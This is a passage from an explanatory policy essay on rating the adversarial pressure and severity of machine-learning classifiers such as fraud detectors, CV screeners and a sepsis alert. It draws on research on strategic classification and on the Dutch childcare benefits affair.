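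Some public evidence supports the extreme ratings. Raff and colleagues describe a fraud at a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to approve invoices. Criminals animated stolen photographs with deepfakes and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues also observe that hospitals don't yet seem to suffer such attacks, because criminals earn more from ransomware, which locks a hospital's computers until it pays. Someone who could secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's record. The low rating for the sepsis alert therefore covers only attempts to fool it. The hospital's network still faces many attackers, and ransomware could disable the alert.

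### Two close calls

The card-fraud detector gets one point for reuse, because a type of shop or an amount that avoids suspicion can work on many cards for a while. That point is debatable, since what works on one card may not work on the next, and without it the detector would drop to low pressure. There is little doubt about the number of attackers, since card thieves are organised and numerous. A bank that wrongly rated pressure as low might cut back its investigators and not discover the mistake for weeks.

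The CV screener also has exactly six points. Applicants want the job badly, but most send one application per vacancy, wait weeks and never learn why they failed. Tricks such as hidden keywords spread online, though in a ranking they lose their value once everyone uses them. If the employer showed applicants a score for how well their CV matched the job, access would get two points and the total would be seven. If the employer used its own screener only for internal promotions, a bypass would be useless elsewhere and the total would fall to five. The employer has to rate the screener based on how it uses it, since the vendor may not know these details.

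### What each combination requires

The two ratings give four combinations, each with its own duties for the owner:

| | Low pressure | High pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low severity | Test accuracy before launch, then make occasional checks for drift | Watch for bypasses continuously, measure time-to-bypass and response time, and keep someone ready to make repairs |
| High severity | Test thoroughly in the real setting, compare errors between groups of people, and provide human review, explanations and appeals | Do all of this, and also have experts attack the system before launch and plan for the day a bypass works |

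The sepsis alert and the spam filter need almost opposite treatment. The hospital should test any change carefully before nurses rely on it, and tell staff which measurements triggered a warning. The email company should make changes quickly and tell senders little about why it blocked their messages. A law that applied the hospital's duties to the spam filter would slow repairs, while one that applied the email company's duties to the hospital would make it spend money watching for attackers who aren't there.

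The longer an owner takes to respond to attacks, the less it can rely on a system under high pressure. If a bank needs months to notice that an identity check has accepted a fake face, it should limit the damage a new account can do in the meantime, perhaps by capping transfers. A company that gives an assistant email access can require the user's approval before the assistant sends a password or changes payment details. These limits work even against a bypass that nobody has discovered yet.

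Response time also matters for the sepsis alert, although nobody is trying to fool it. If a laboratory starts reporting a blood test in different units, the alert may fail for every patient until somebody notices. The hospital needs a way for nurses to report missed cases, but it doesn't have to hide how the alert works.

### Managing attacks without a robust model

Raff and colleagues offer the most practical objection to this concern about attackers. Training a model to resist manipulation can easily take 100 times the computation of ordinary training, and sometimes over 1,000 times. They argue that most companies would do better to change the system around the model. A company can require a credit card or a registered key to use the model. It can retrain regularly, so an attack developed against the old version may stop working. To protect its training data from poisoning, it can attach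 a digital signature to each example and its label, which reveals any later change to either.

The paper applies its two-part rating to eight published cases and finds that measures outside the model would have helped in most of them. The Chinese tax office, for example, could have registered people in person and issued each a cryptographic key. The antivirus product Cylance was an exception. Researchers fooled it with strings of text that it associated with harmless files. Since anyone could obtain and study the product, a robust model was one of the few remedies left.

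The objection is a good argument against requiring a robust model in every system under high pressure, but not against rating the pressure, because an owner needs some such rating to choose among these measures. Raff and colleagues themselves recommend that governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products first assess which attacks are plausible, then decide where robustness is worth its drawbacks. Their own remedy for the tax office, registration in person, would stop most deepfakes, but the office would also have to weigh the hardship for people who live far away or cannot travel.

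They also suggest checking a rating against evidence by having people carefully review a random sample of the system's decisions. Suppose they review 1,000 and find no attacks. If attacks made up 0.3% of inputs, the reviewers would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one, so the true share is probably lower. But a system that makes a million decisions a day could still face almost 3,000 attacks daily. The review also misses any attack the reviewers fail to recognise, and it describes only the period before an adversary finds the next bypass.

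### Ratings that go out of date

A legal category is supposed to last for years, but adversaries can change their methods in weeks. A company could meet every requirement of its rating and then learn from a newly published bypass that it had prepared for the wrong attackers.

Most of the five answers change more slowly than that. Access, the cost of an attempt and the scope for reuse depend largely on how the owner has set up the system. The number of attackers can change quickly, but the scale is too coarse to register much of that change. The spam filter, for example, would have scored two points for attackers both before and after the disruption of the phishing service Tycoon2FA.

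A law could require owners to keep a rating up to date without setting the rating itself. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, recommend something like this for the most advanced models. They want developers to reclassify a model at set points, from before training until after release. They also want the classification to reflect what malicious people can do, and suggest that government AI security institutes supply this information, since developers may not have it. Their tiers combine everything into expected harm, but the timetable would suit a two-part rating just as well.

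A system should be rated again between regular reviews as soon as its use changes, it gives outsiders more feedback or somebody publishes a bypass. Suppose an insurer starts paying farmers whenever the cooperative's crop forecast falls below a certain yield. Farmers who send in measurements from their own fields now have a reason to make their crops look worse than they are. The gain rises from zero to two points and access from zero to at least one, although the model hasn't changed. A review every two years could easily miss such a change.

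The drawback of this reply is that a small company would have to find time for another assessment, whereas large banks already employ people who track attackers. The small company would probably copy last year's answers unless somebody checked them.

### Gaming without malice

Many people who try to influence a classifier are doing nothing wrong, though the word "adversary" suggests they are. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) defines gaming as methods that give someone an unintended advantage "while not dishonest or against the rules". In its example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do better. If the school chooses pupils by the number of books at home, parents can fill the attic with books nobody reads.

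They describe this as a game in two moves. The school publishes its rule, and each family then decides whether a place is worth more than the cost of meeting the rule. Suppose the school wants families that already had at least 100 books, and families will buy up to 49 more to get in. If the school asks for 100 books, families that started with 51 will get in. If it allows for this gaming and asks for 149, exactly the families it wanted can get in, because a family with 99 would have to buy 50.

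But a family with 100 books now has to buy 49 more to get a place it already deserved. The calculation also assumes everyone can afford the same number of extra books. According to *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), studies in this field typically assume that everyone faces the same cost to change their data and that the designer knows this cost. If a poorer family with 100 books can buy only 20 more, the stricter rule shuts it out, while a richer family with fewer books may get in.

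Hardt and colleagues reject the idea that one side's gain must be the other's loss, because a good pupil and a good school both benefit when the school admits the pupil. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2019) similarly describes students and spammers as wanting a good result for themselves, with no wish to damage the classifier. Hardt and colleagues' method nevertheless did better than a standard classifier on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, even when people gamed the system only a little and the researchers had only roughly estimated the cost of doing so.

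The five questions don't depend on anybody's morals. A thousand applicants who hide keywords in their CVs can make a screener as unreliable as a thousand fraudsters could, so the employer needs to know about them. Its response should depend on what they have done. Reporting them to the police like card thieves would be absurd, but the employer can ignore invisible text, or give less weight to keywords and more to a work sample, without punishing anyone.

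The employer also has to distinguish gaming from real improvement. An applicant who learns a programming language because the screener rewards it has changed the input, but a higher score is now correct. The applicant isn't an adversary, because they haven't tried to make the system err. Hardt and colleagues' model cannot represent this distinction, because in it the correct decision always depends on what the person was like before the change.

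### When honest people are treated as adversaries

The Dutch childcare benefits affair is the best reason to be wary of rating adversarial pressure at all. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch government adopted harsh, highly automated measures from 2011 because it feared that people were gaming the benefits system. In 2013 the tax authorities introduced a model that learned to score how likely an application was to be inaccurate. The model used Dutch nationality as an input, and applicants without it got higher risk scores.

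The authorities suspended the benefits of parents whom the model selected, then investigated them. A missing signature could lead them to demand back everything a family had received. If parents they had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, officials automatically recorded them as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence and did not let them repay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The authorities also had to recover enough money to pay for the fraud detection, which gave them a reason to accuse more people.

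Amnesty International found that the authorities had falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers. Some lost their homes, and the affair brought down the government in 2021. The number of victims remains disputed. According to an investigation by the newspaper NRC, cited in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the finance ministry compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims. The courts are still dealing with the consequences. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions, refers to a ruling published on 25 November that held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent.

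Amnesty International acknowledges that the model was only one part of the affair. The rules were harsh, and officials could have treated a missing signature as a mistake. But the affair began with a belief about adversaries, and an official who shared that belief in 2013 would probably have rated the pressure high.

A high rating for a system is very weak evidence that any one claimant has committed fraud. Suppose 1% of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of honest claimants. It flags 800 fraudsters and 4,950 honest people, so 86% of those flagged are innocent. If an agency stopped payments to everyone flagged, it would harm about six honest claimants for every fraudster it caught. A high rating can justify monitoring the system more closely and repairing it faster, but it can't justify taking money from a person before somebody has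 examined the case.

A separate severity rating would probably have given the parents some protection. A family that loses childcare benefit can lose its income and its home, so severity was high whether or not fraud was common. Under the duties above, the authorities would have had to compare errors between groups, explain their decisions and offer appeals. The comparison might have exposed the effect of the nationality question early. To answer the five questions, the authorities would also have had to say what evidence they had of organised fraud. In 2013 the National Ombudsman said there was less benefit fraud than the government claimed.

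None of this would have stopped a government determined to be tough. It could have filled in the severity rating and ignored it, or used the pressure rating to justify what it already wanted to do. A law could reduce that danger by using the pressure rating only to set duties for the system's owner, never as a reason to suspect or penalise a user.

The Dutch benefits agency now uses another algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of money, so that its advisers can offer them help. By June 2024, more than 1,800 parents had accepted, and the agency had found most of them with the algorithm. But in 2025 the national Court of Audit warned that colleagues who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes (Dagblad010, *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme*, 2026). Parents who fear this may refuse the help, and then the agency will learn about their honest mistakes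 only after their debts have grown.
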